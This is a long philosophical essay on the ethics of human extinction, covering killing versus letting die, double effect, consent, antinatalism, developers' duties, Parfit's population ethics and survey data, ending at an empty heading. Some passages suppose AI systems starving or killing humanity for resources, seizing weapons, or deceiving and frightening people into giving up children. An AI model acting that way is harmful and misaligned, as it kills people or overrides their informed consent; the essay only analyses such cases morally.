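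The distinction between killing and letting die may matter less for extinction than for small numbers of deaths. If Greenblatt is right about how little AI systems would have to give up to spare humanity, keeping those resources couldn't justify letting 8.2 billion people starve, let alone killing them, so on Quinn's view the two could be equally bad, as in the bathtub case. Jonathan Bennett reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid, and that there is no moral difference when both are equally easy to avoid. A system that controlled a planet's industry could very easily feed everyone.

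### Intended harm and side effects

Intention is separate from the distinction between doing and allowing, since Jones allows a death on purpose and a driver can kill someone without noticing. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, harm intended as a goal or as a means to one is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect. A common test for intent is whether the plan would have failed if the victims had somehow survived.

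One way to test whether deaths are intended is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if people survived. A plan to wipe out humanity with a pathogen would fail, so those deaths are intended. If AI systems cause a famine by building solar panels, the panels would generate just as much electricity if hungry people found something else to eat, so the famine is a side effect. The test works less well for AI systems that harvest people's bodies for materials. They would still get the atoms they need if people could somehow live without bodies, but it would be absurd to call the deaths a side effect for that reason. Many defenders of the doctrine of double effect avoid this conclusion by treating the use of people's bodies for one's own ends much like intending to harm them.

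The doctrine of double effect also classifies wars differently from the rule of transferred intent that Critch and Tsimerman follow. Under double effect, a government that sends drones against an enemy army intends the deaths of the enemy soldiers, but not those of its own citizens in the counterattack.

The doctrine of double effect permits foreseen harm as a side effect only when the goal is important enough to justify it. More electricity for machines is not a good enough reason to starve the human species. The doctrine would matter more if there were a serious reason for causing the harm, for example if a government could stop an AI takeover only by cutting power to cities, knowing that some hospital patients would die.

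In international law, starving a group can be genocide just as shooting its members can. Article II of the Genocide Convention of 1948 covers killing members of a group, and paragraph (c) covers deliberately inflicting "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". Paragraph (d) adds measures intended to prevent births within the group, so forced sterilisation can also be genocide. But the convention requires an intent to destroy the group, so a famine that was only a by-product of cheap solar power would fall outside it. The convention also protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and humanity as a whole is none of these.

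### Consent

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, compares ten imagined extinctions by five features of the process. Akova asks how much people suffered, whether those living near the end consented, and whether anyone designed the outcome. The other two features are legitimacy, which concerns how the decision was made, and reversibility. Six of the scenarios show how the features can separate:

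| Scenario | Suffering | Consent | Design | Legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI | High | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Oligarchic Intervention | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Flawed Mass Sterilisation 1 | High | Mixed | Present | Present |
| Flawed Mass Sterilisation 2 | Absent | Mixed | Present | Present |
| A Bad Future | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Migration to Digital Heavens | Absent | Present | Present | Present |

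All six scenarios are irreversible. In the first, an AI system takes control of weapons of mass destruction and accidentally destroys humanity. In "Oligarchic Intervention", a small group releases an odourless gas that instantly kills everyone, including themselves. In "A Bad Future", people facing ecological collapse volunteer for a painless death.

Oligarchic Intervention is a mass murder and A Bad Future is a collective suicide, yet the two cases differ only in consent and legitimacy. This is a strong reason to think that consent matters. In the two flawed sterilisation cases, a handful of survivors agree to sterilise themselves, but the procedure unexpectedly kills them, painfully in one case and painlessly in the other. Akova marks their consent as mixed because they agreed to the end of humanity but not to their own deaths.

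The table also omits how much life people lose, which isn't one of Akova's features. A Bad Future and Migration to Digital Heavens therefore have identical entries, although everyone dies in the first, while in the second people copy their minds into a digital paradise and may or may not survive the transfer. We also couldn't simply add up the columns because, as Kagan argued against Rachels, the same feature can matter differently in different cases. Careful design, for example, makes a voluntary sterilisation programme safer but makes the oligarchs' attack more sinister.

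Akova treats consent and legitimacy as separate. In one example, 60% of the world's adults vote to sterilise everyone. The decision might have some claim to legitimacy, but billions of people would not have consented. In another, elected governments stumble into a nuclear war. Their citizens voted for them but did not agree to extinction, or perhaps even to the war.

Consent can also be invalid because of how it was obtained. If the AI in Torres's example uses honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and people remain free to disagree, they have consented. If it lies to them about their children's prospects, or keeps them lonely and frightened until they give up on the future, their consent is no more valid than that of a patient whose doctor lied about the operation. Nobody dies early, but the AI has still wronged the people who would otherwise have wanted children.

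A harder case is a system that tells people only true things but selects them with great skill to lead people to a particular decision. One reasonable test is whether people would still have agreed if they had known how and why the system was persuading them. It also matters whether they can reverse their decision, as they can't after permanent sterilisation.

### Killing-extinction and dying-extinction

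A person can think humanity should end and still oppose killing everyone. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if no new people came into existence and humanity went extinct as a result. He distinguishes *killing-extinction*, in which something kills the members of the species, from *dying-extinction*, in which they live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He accepts only dying-extinction, and only if people choose not to have children.

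Benatar argues that this is consistent with thinking life so bad, because a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. In his view, people who already exist have an interest in going on, while those who never exist miss nothing. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) examines two reasons Benatar gives for thinking death bad, that it deprives people of the good things in life and that it annihilates them. Leak considers it unresolved whether Benatar's view still implies that death is better than living on.

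Future generations make the problem harder. Killing everyone would harm the people alive, but it would also prevent what Benatar considers the much larger harm of creating all their descendants. He calculates that one couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations if every couple has three children. Someone who wanted only to minimise total harm would seem to have a strong case for a quick, painless killing-extinction. Antinatalists, who oppose having children, can resist this if they hold that people may not kill even to prevent greater harm to others. Benatar discusses views of this kind, on which it is wrong to take someone's healthy kidney by force even if the recipient would gain more than the donor lost. According to *Better never to kill?*, most antinatalists, including Benatar, find it abhorrent to suggest that humanity should end other sentient lives to stop their suffering.

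Even dying-extinction raises moral questions about how it should happen. Benatar illustrates phased extinction by imagining births continuing at about three-quarters of the replacement rate, so that the population shrinks more gradually. But on his view, this harms the people born during the decline to benefit those already alive. He considers the objection that it treats the people born as mere means, which might make it wrong even if it reduced the total harm.

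### When a machine does the killing

A shark that kills a swimmer harms him but doesn't wrong him, because sharks can't act on moral reasons. If an AI system can't either, it does nothing wrong by killing people, however terrible the result. Kamm thinks part of the objection to killing still applies, because a machine can violate people's moral status by killing them, just as a person can. Other objections depend on the killer's point of view, and these might not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

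Unlike sharks, AI systems have designers and owners. Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the tracks, but lets it run because she wants to reach her destination. Quinn thinks that she kills the person, although she does nothing, because the train is running on her behalf. If she had left it running for some unrelated reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, she would only have let the person die. By the same reasoning, a company that could shut down a dangerous system but leaves it running for the profits would itself be killing the system's victims.

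Other developers might regret releasing a dangerous system. Hanna discusses a case in which someone has poisoned a teapot and still has time to warn the man who will drink from it. It seems that the poisoner must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. But she may not drive over an unconscious bystander to deliver a warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Similarly, these developers would have a stronger duty than anyone else to stop the system, but they would not be permitted to do whatever it took.

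Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that societies have not yet established. Rules about who must monitor a system after its release would be one example.

A developer can't turn killing into letting die by saying that a rival would have built the same system anyway. Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done exactly the same. Franz has still killed the man, and Hans's readiness to take over doesn't make that any less wrong. The developer could argue that it had made the danger smaller than the rival would have, but it would need to show that this was true.

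Developers have to decide before anyone knows whether harm will follow. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and the people at risk haven't agreed to it. But nobody can avoid imposing risks altogether. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. Unforeseen benefits may be just as likely, but Mogensen and MacAskill reply that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

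Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm is harder to justify only when an act increases somebody's risk in advance. Driving to the shops doesn't, as far as anyone can tell, make any particular person in 2300 more likely to be harmed, but building a system that might kill everyone does increase people's risk.

Developers could respond that AI will also reduce risks, perhaps by curing diseases. If it added one percentage point to everyone's chance of dying early but removed two, everyone's overall risk would fall. But the effects would differ between people. A healthy child has less to gain from new cures than an old man with cancer, and more years to lose. Developers may also still need the consent of people who would be safer overall, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent for an operation that would improve the patient's chances.

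Developers can't ask 8.2 billion people individually for consent, and giving everyone a veto would block even ordinary projects such as power stations. It seems more reasonable to expect developers to publish what they know about the risk and reduce it as far as they can. They should also get approval from a body that answers to the people at risk, and keep the ability to stop. Ordinary companies can justify some risks partly by promising to compensate anyone they injure, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

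### Whether the manner makes the outcome worse

Consequentialists can accept much of this as a guide to blame while denying that it affects how bad extinction would be. On their view, 8.2 billion painless deaths are equally bad whether a natural gas cloud or a group of oligarchs causes them. Quinn partly agrees, since he doesn't claim that killing has an intrinsic badness that letting die lacks.

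To test the consequentialist reply, suppose there is a 1% chance that the oligarchs will gas everyone this year and a 1% chance that a natural cloud will do the same, and we can prevent only one. Many people would probably choose to stop the oligarchs. But if the natural risk were 1.1%, stopping the oligarchs would result in 8.2 million more expected deaths than stopping the cloud. Each person would face a 1.1% chance of dying by accident to avoid a 1% chance of being murdered. Few people would want that for themselves or their children. So if murder makes the outcome worse than an accident would, it seems to make it only slightly worse.

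Lack of consent is harder to treat as a matter of blame alone. A consequentialist can say that the volunteers in A Bad Future lose less than the oligarchs' victims because the volunteers' lives were going to be grim. But suppose the victims faced the same grim future and wanted to live through it anyway. If wellbeing is all that counts, the two outcomes are equally bad. Many people would say that the victims lose more, because they also lose the chance to decide for themselves. A consequentialist can count this as a loss to the victims, but then how humanity ends does affect how bad the outcome is.

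### Choosing which pathway to prevent

Akova argues that preventing the worse kinds of extinction should take priority and get more resources. That is reasonable if other things are equal, but they rarely are. A charity with a fixed budget should care much less about how wicked each pathway would be than about how likely it is, how many people it would kill and whether the money would help. It also shouldn't ignore a pathway just because nobody intends it. As Critch and Tsimerman point out, human survival requires avoiding every kind of omnicide on their list.

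How the end comes about matters more for people who are causing the risk. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people should give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid allowing it. Removing a barrier that would have prevented harm falls somewhere in between. Kamm applies a similar thought to Rachels's example of the drowned cousins. If killing one of the men would bring his cousin back to life, she thinks we could kill Smith, who drowned his cousin, but not Jones, who watched his drown. In the same way, a company whose system endangers everyone should pay for reducing the danger before governments ask others to, and it can't make up for the danger by donating to asteroid defence.

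Intention also affects which defences will work. People who want to end humanity will look for ways around any safeguard. Solar companies have no interest in causing a famine, so a law reserving enough farmland for food might prevent one, as long as people could still enforce it.

Consent limits what anyone may do to prevent extinction. Force is justified to stop someone from releasing a pathogen, but forcing people to have children would be a serious wrong even if humanity were dying out. Akova says that preventing an extinction people have asked for is paternalistic. This is right if the aim is to protect them from their own choice, but less clearly right if the aim is to protect something else, such as humanity's future. A government could still try to change people's minds, expose an AI system that had lied to them, and make it easier to raise children.

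## Whether people who are never born count as a loss

If everyone freely stopped having children, nothing would be threatening the people alive, so a government that wanted humanity to continue could not claim to be protecting them. It could still argue that it would be bad if future generations never existed. Equivalence views and further-loss views disagree most sharply about whether that is true.

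In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which step is larger. He thinks most people would choose the step from peace to the 99% war, because it includes nearly all the deaths. But he believes the step from 99% to 100% is "very much greater", because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If all the history civilisation could have were a day, he writes, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

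Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The survivors of the 99% war would probably rebuild, and humanity could then last for a very long time.
2. Life in that long future would be good on balance.
3. It is worse if this future never happens, even though nobody is left to miss it.
4. The future is worth far more than what the victims of the 99% war lose.

Whether survivors could rebuild depends on what killed everyone else. After a war, 80 million survivors might start again. But an AI system that had killed 99% of people would probably still be there, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild. In that case, the deaths of the last 1% would add little to the loss even on Parfit's view, because humanity would already have lost nearly everything when the first 99% died.

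The fourth premise follows from the second and third if every year of good life counts equally, whenever someone lives it. Suppose that after the 99% war the population takes a thousand years to return to 8.2 billion. Compared with peace, humanity loses at most a thousand years of life at full population. If everyone dies, humanity also loses all the years after that. So on the total view, the step from 99% to 100% is larger than the step from peace to 99% as long as humanity would have lasted more than a thousand years after recovering. If it would have lasted a billion years, the second step is about a million times larger.

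Parfit says that two groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians would say that destroying humanity is so terrible because it would prevent most of the happiness there could have been. The other group cares most about what Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods" of science, art and moral progress, whose highest achievements may be centuries away. Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, had already applied the utilitarian argument to births. In *The Methods of Ethics* he found nothing wrong with some people choosing celibacy, but held that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Because his example involves no killing, it tests whether people who are never born count as a loss more directly than a nuclear war does.

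Parfit used a similar example in his last essay, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). He imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died. If the population would otherwise have stayed the same size, people live about as many life-years in that millennium either way, so on the total view almost all of the loss comes afterwards. Parfit thinks it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people. He grants that in earlier centuries it was fairly plausible to think life too full of suffering to pass on, but he expects our successors to be able to prevent most of that suffering. If he is wrong about that, the second premise would be in doubt, but most of his critics attack the third.

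### Making people happy and making happy people

In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality tells us to make existing people happy but is neutral about creating new happy people. He was a utilitarian of sorts, but he thought happiness matters because it is good for somebody. A couple who decide against having a child have not deprived anyone, however happy the child would have been. Narveson concluded that it would not be bad if everyone voluntarily decided not to have children, and that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. If he is right, killing 100% of people rather than 99%, in Parfit's comparison, would be worse only because of the additional 82 million deaths.

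Most people find the claim about the couple easy to accept, but it is harder to reconcile with their views about misery. If the couple knew that their child would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to conceive it. Why should a child's future misery count against having it when its future happiness doesn't count in favour? Narveson can answer that if they have the miserable child, someone will have a complaint, whereas nobody can complain about not having been born. This is quite convincing as an account of what parents owe to people. But Parfit's premise is about which outcomes are better, and on that question neutrality faces a problem that the philosopher John Broome identified and Johann Frick discusses in *On the survival of humanity* (2017).

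Suppose that there are three possible worlds:

- Ann lives alone, at level 5.
- Ann lives at level 5 and Ben at level 1, a life just worth living.
- Ann lives at level 4 and Ben at level 3.

If adding Ben is neutral, then Ann alone at 5 is no better than Ann at 5 with Ben at 1. Ann at 4 with Ben at 3 is better than Ann at 5 with Ben at 1, because Ben gains two levels and Ann loses only one. But Ann at 4 with Ben at 3 should be worse than Ann alone at 5, because Ann has lost a level and Ben's existence is supposed to be neutral. It follows that Ann alone at 5 is better than Ann at 5 with Ben at 1, which contradicts the assumption that adding Ben is neutral. To keep neutrality, we have to say that Ann's loss does not make things worse when Ben is added. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels out harms.

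An AI system that killed everyone would likewise harm 8.2 billion people and prevent an enormous number of others from existing. If a change in who exists can keep a harm from making the outcome worse, someone who believes in neutrality may be unable to say that the attack made the world worse, which is absurd. They can avoid this conclusion by comparing each pair of outcomes separately, and say that any outcome that is worse for Ann and better for nobody is worse, however the two compare with a third. Some philosophers accept this, but it means we can no longer rank outcomes from best to worst.

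Like neutrality, the total view has an implication that is hard to accept. It implies that for any population of people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit calls this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. One way we might try to count unborn people as a loss without accepting it is to judge outcomes by the average quality of life, but this view has its own problems. In Parfit's case "How Only France Survives", a disease makes nearly everyone in the world sterile, and French scientists can produce only enough antidote for France. The French end up slightly worse off than they would have been, and many of the last people in other countries have worse lives. But because everyone else's descendants would have lived a little less well than the French, the average over the whole future goes up. It would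 be absurd to call this an improvement. The average view also makes the badness of a birth depend on irrelevant facts. If we count everyone who has ever lived, then the better off the ancient Egyptians were, the more likely it is that having a child today makes things worse.

Parfit hoped to find a theory, which he called Theory X, that had none of these implications, and he admitted in 1984 that he had failed. Since every existing theory has some implication that almost nobody likes, one bad implication is a weak reason to conclude that people who are never born do or do not count.

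### The non-identity problem

There is a simple person-affecting argument against the third premise. An outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody, and if people freely choose to stop having children, the outcome is worse for nobody. Parfit calls the first claim the Narrow Telic Principle ("telic" because it concerns outcomes). He thinks it is deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and argues against it by comparing three women.

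Ruth is pregnant. If she takes a painless treatment, her child will live to eighty. Otherwise, the child will die of a disease at forty. Sarah isn't pregnant, but any child she conceives will die of the same disease at forty, after a life that would probably be well worth living. If Clare conceives now, her child will also die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a child who lives to eighty.

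Ruth should obviously take the treatment, and most people would say that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. But waiting would not help the child Clare would conceive now. If she waited, that child would never exist, and a different child would live to eighty. Conceiving now is therefore worse for nobody, so the Narrow Telic Principle implies that the outcome is no worse. This is called the *non-identity problem*.

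The non-identity problem can arise on a large scale, because small changes in people's lives affect when they conceive and therefore which children they have. Suppose a large community chooses a cheap energy policy that speeds up global warming, and centuries later floods and droughts kill many people. Under a cleaner policy, people would have led different lives and had different children, so the victims would never have been born. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them. Parfit thinks the policy clearly still did something bad.

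Person-affecting views can easily condemn harm to future people if the same people would have been born anyway. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills and injures thousands. Checking the tank would not have changed who was born, so the technician's laziness was worse for these people.

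Many philosophers think the non-identity problem refutes narrow person-affecting views, though some still accept them. Others hold what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, on which we have a reason to avoid bad effects like those of the energy policy, but a weaker one than if the policy had made particular people worse off. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether the effects are worse for particular people.

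But even if Parfit is right, this doesn't show that extinction is a further loss. Clare is choosing which child to have, whereas people who ended births would be choosing whether there are any children at all. That is more like Sarah's choice, and few people think Sarah must have a child because it would have a good life. Someone could say that it doesn't matter whether there are future people, but that if there are, it is better that they live to eighty than to forty. Parfit treats these as separate questions and calls cases with different numbers of people the hardest. The non-identity problem removes the simplest argument against counting unborn people, but anyone who wants to count them still needs an argument for doing so.

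Parfit's solution is to widen the person-affecting view. On a wide view, creating someone with a good life benefits them, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. An end to births would then be worse because it means giving up these benefits. This keeps the idea that what matters is how people fare, but it also brings back the threat of the Repugnant Conclusion, since a huge number of small benefits might add up to more than a smaller number of large ones. Parfit rejected wide principles for this reason in the 1980s but later came to believe that one of them could avoid the conclusion.

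Another response is to judge the act separately from its outcome. David Boonin accepts that Clare's choice and the energy policy make things go worse, but argues that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for nobody. He compares such acts to keeping a small sum that an aid agency could use to save a distant child. It would be better to give, but most people think it isn't wrong to keep the money. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. That principle applies to Clare if waiting would be no worse for her. It doesn't apply to people who would have to raise children they don't want, or give up nine centuries of life. So even on Parfit's principle, a voluntary end to births might be a terrible outcome without anyone having acted wrongly.

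### What the last generation could reject

Finneron-Burns asks what makes an act wrong, so she does not need to rank outcomes. Under the contractualism she uses, people can object to a principle only because of its effects on individuals. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong and accepts only the two that concern harm to living people: pain or death, and psychological trauma. In her view, the absence of future people does not in itself make extinction wrong.

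On her account, then, whether a pathway is wrong depends on what it does to the living. The attack and the famine are wrong because they kill people. Sterilising people against their will is wrong even if it is painless, because it takes away something many of them have strong reason to want. But if everyone freely stopped having children and was content with that, nobody would have grounds to object. If most people stopped but a minority dreaded growing old in an emptying world, that minority would have a complaint, though hardly one strong enough to require anyone else to become a parent.

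Beard and Kaczmarek argue against the assumption that non-existence can't harm merely possible people and so gives them no claim to come into existence. They broadly agree with Finneron-Burns and Frick about why extinction would be wrong, but say that nothing in contractualism itself prevents us from also giving weight to the interests of people who might never exist. They conclude that anyone who wants to exclude these interests must give a further argument. Clare's case supports them to some extent, because what makes her choice wrong seems to be what she could have done for a child who never comes to exist.

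Suppose they are right and possible people do have claims. Contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time, without adding them up. They would weigh one possible child's complaint about never existing against one couple's complaint about having to raise a child they don't want. The couple's complaint would presumably be stronger, as it is in ordinary life. If no couple wanted children, births would stop and nobody would have acted wrongly. Reaching anything like Parfit's conclusion from contractualism would therefore require adding up billions of small claims, which many people become contractualists to avoid.

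### Benatar's asymmetry

Narveson and Finneron-Burns find nothing wrong with a painless, voluntary end to births. Benatar thinks it would be an improvement. He relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, though nobody enjoys the absence |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody goes without |

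Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and that existing has no real advantage as far as pleasure is concerned, because nobody is deprived of the pleasures that a person who never exists would have had. He illustrates the point about pleasure with two people, Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill but would recover slowly if he did. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. If pleasure is like quick recovery, any life with some pain in it is worse than never existing, and it would be best for humanity to die out.

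Benatar supports the table by appealing to beliefs many people already hold. They think it is wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but don't think they have a duty to create happy children. They feel sorry for people who suffer in a distant country, but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. The asymmetry in the table would explain both differences.

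Many critics object that Benatar's argument implies it would have been better not to start a life that is wonderful apart from a single pinprick. He accepts this, adding that the harm would be tiny. A more serious objection is that the right-hand column of the table seems to use two standards. If absent pleasure is not bad because nobody exists to miss it, then absent pain is not good, because nobody exists to feel relieved. We could still call absent pain good, perhaps for the sake of the person who would have suffered, but then we could equally call absent pleasure bad for the sake of the person who would have been happy. Benatar answers that no other account explains our beliefs about children and islanders so well. That is doubtful, because a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits would explain the beliefs about children, and the reason we don't mourn the islanders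 may simply be that we rarely mourn anyone we can't picture.

A much milder asymmetry can also favour extinction. Parfit considers the view that, within any period, there is a limit to how much value extra good lives can add, but no limit to how bad extra suffering can be. This view appeals to many people and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But in a large enough population, the suffering would outweigh everything good, even if only one person in ten billion had a life not worth living. A future in which almost everyone flourishes would then be worse than no future. Parfit finds this absurd and removes the limit on the value of good lives. Someone who keeps the limit has to hope that humanity either stays small or eliminates bad lives.

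### Losses that are not lost wellbeing

Some further-loss views don't count happy lives at all. Frick agrees with Narveson that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy, but thinks we should try to ensure humanity's survival. Fanciullo summarises Frick's view as saying that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much like wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures, and that responding properly to this value requires being disposed to ensure that humanity survives. This explains why it is no cause for regret if one couple has no children, but might be if a whole generation has none. Since the value depends on humanity's survival, it doesn't seem to require ten billion people rather than one billion.

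On this view a painless, voluntary end to births is bad. Frick can also agree with Parfit that going from 99% of people dead to 100% involves a loss with no parallel between 0% and 99%, but it is less clear that he can agree about the size of that loss. Very few people would let a million strangers die to save a cathedral. Humanity may be worth far more than a cathedral, but knowing that it has value for its own sake isn't enough to weigh that value against 8.2 billion deaths. The view also leaves open how much people must do to keep humanity going. Someone who is forbidden to burn a great painting doesn't have to spend twenty years restoring one, and raising a child is a similar commitment.

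It is also uncertain whether the value lies in the species itself or in what people can think and make. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. Such a virus would leave the value intact on the first view but destroy nearly all of it on the second.

The philosopher Owen Clifton has asked whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction is bad. In an abstract published by Queen's University, he notes an objection to the utilitarian answer that applies even if we reject neutrality about births. Postponing extinction seems very important if the future would be a utopia, but not if it would be a dystopia. Yet the dystopia could contain more total happiness, for example if it had many more people. The intuition about dystopia is also a difficulty for Frick if humanity keeps its value however badly people live.

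Scheffler argues that valuing something involves seeing a reason for it to continue. If someone claims to value a friendship, a forest or a tradition but sees no such reason, we doubt that they value it. Most of what we value depends on there being people after us, so valuing it already gives us reasons to want humanity to last. This argument doesn't depend on his prediction that people would despair if everyone became infertile, because they could stay cheerful and still have a reason to regret what was happening.

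But people can value a holiday or a fireworks display without wanting it to go on for ever, and they may care more that a tradition ends well than that it never ends. Scheffler's argument also depends on people having such attachments. Toby Handfield accepts something close to this and argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but that these will probably come to favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between duties to what they love and a duty to let humanity end. If the partial reasons are the important ones, much of the apparent further loss is a loss to the last generations, and it would be smaller if they had finished what they cared about.

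Others do think humanity has something to finish. Jonathan Bennett wrote that humanity's "biological and spiritual adventure" seemed worth continuing, and suggested that there might be some duty to complete important business. He called this a personal preference and did not claim a principle behind it. The argument is more persuasive for some projects than for others. A complete theory of physics could be finished, after which it would give no reason to go on. Building a just society can't be completed, because people have to keep it going. But justice is mainly good for the people who live under it, and it is hard to see why its absence from an empty planet would be a pity.

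Hans Jonas and Toby Ord both discuss the loss of beings who can act for moral reasons. Jonas held that, as far as we know, morality exists in the physical world only through human beings, and he concluded that we must never act in ways that destroy the possibility of human life in future. Ord considers the possibility that humans are the only moral agents who will ever arise in the universe. If so, our extinction would leave nobody who could do something because it was right. It isn't obvious that this would be bad, because moral agents are valuable partly for preventing and repairing wrongs, and without moral agents nobody would commit any. Animals would still suffer, though, and only moral agents could decide to help them. The argument for preserving moral agents is strongest if one thinks moral choice is worth having for itself, as an achievement like art or science.

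### How people answer Parfit's question

Parfit was guessing what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put the question to people in Britain and the United States. They had found no earlier studies of how bad ordinary people think extinction would be.

In a survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. Yet when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, they gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint. That is close to Narveson's view that creating happy people is morally neutral.

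The main experiments used three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. They also dropped the nuclear war and the word "peace", which might have influenced the answers. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater in terms of badness, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Other groups saw one of four variations:

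- In the *animals* condition, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the *sterilisation* condition, it immediately made 80% or 100% of people sterile, "meaning they cannot have children".
- In the *salience* condition, the human deaths were as before, but the text reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from losing 80% but not from extinction.
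- In the *utopia* condition, humanity would go on, after a recovery if necessary, to a very long future better than today "in every conceivable way".

The table gives the share who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be greater, as Parfit would.

| Condition | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard wording | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
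| Animals | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

The full samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues replicated the basic result themselves in the US and student samples.

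The sterilisation condition is the most useful for separating killing from elimination, because humanity ends without the deaths. In Britain, it doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit. In the United States, the share rose by ten percentage points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Across the two samples combined, 39% agreed in the sterilisation condition, compared with 22% for the standard wording. The deaths therefore probably draw attention away from the lost future, as the researchers suggest, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

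Most people in the sterilisation condition still thought that sterilising the first 80% of people mattered more than sterilising the last 20%. This doesn't mean that they gave no weight to people who are never born. Being made sterile is a serious harm to anyone who wants children, and the first step sterilises four times as many people as the second. The first step also prevents a great many births. A better test would describe a world in which everyone happily chooses not to have children, leaving only the absence of later generations to object to.

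The results of the salience and utopia conditions can be interpreted in more than one way. Schubert and colleagues think that people neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them, and that they might agree with Parfit more often if they reflected. In support of this, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with him. But telling participants to remember the long-term consequences also hints at the answer the researchers are looking for. In the utopia condition, the description of extinction adds that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", so participants who changed their minds may have been thinking of the loss of existing culture or of happy future people.

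Later surveys suggest that culture and progress matter a good deal. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and 251 more Americans in 2024. They asked how bad extinction would be, not which of Parfit's steps was larger. In each sample, 66% to 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The strongest reasons in the 2022 American sample were that extinction would mean the loss of all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain. On average, participants considered even a painless extinction bad, though less bad than a painful one. That fits a further-loss view better than an equivalence view, although a painless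 extinction can still cut lives short, and most participants had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone.

People who think extinction would be bad don't necessarily make preventing it a priority. In the 2022 American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but when the 2024 sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in 2022 put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should come first. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a city of one million people. The median threshold for extinction in this group was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants, but the group was no more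 willing to put preventing extinction ahead of schools and hospitals.

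## How discount rates change the comparison

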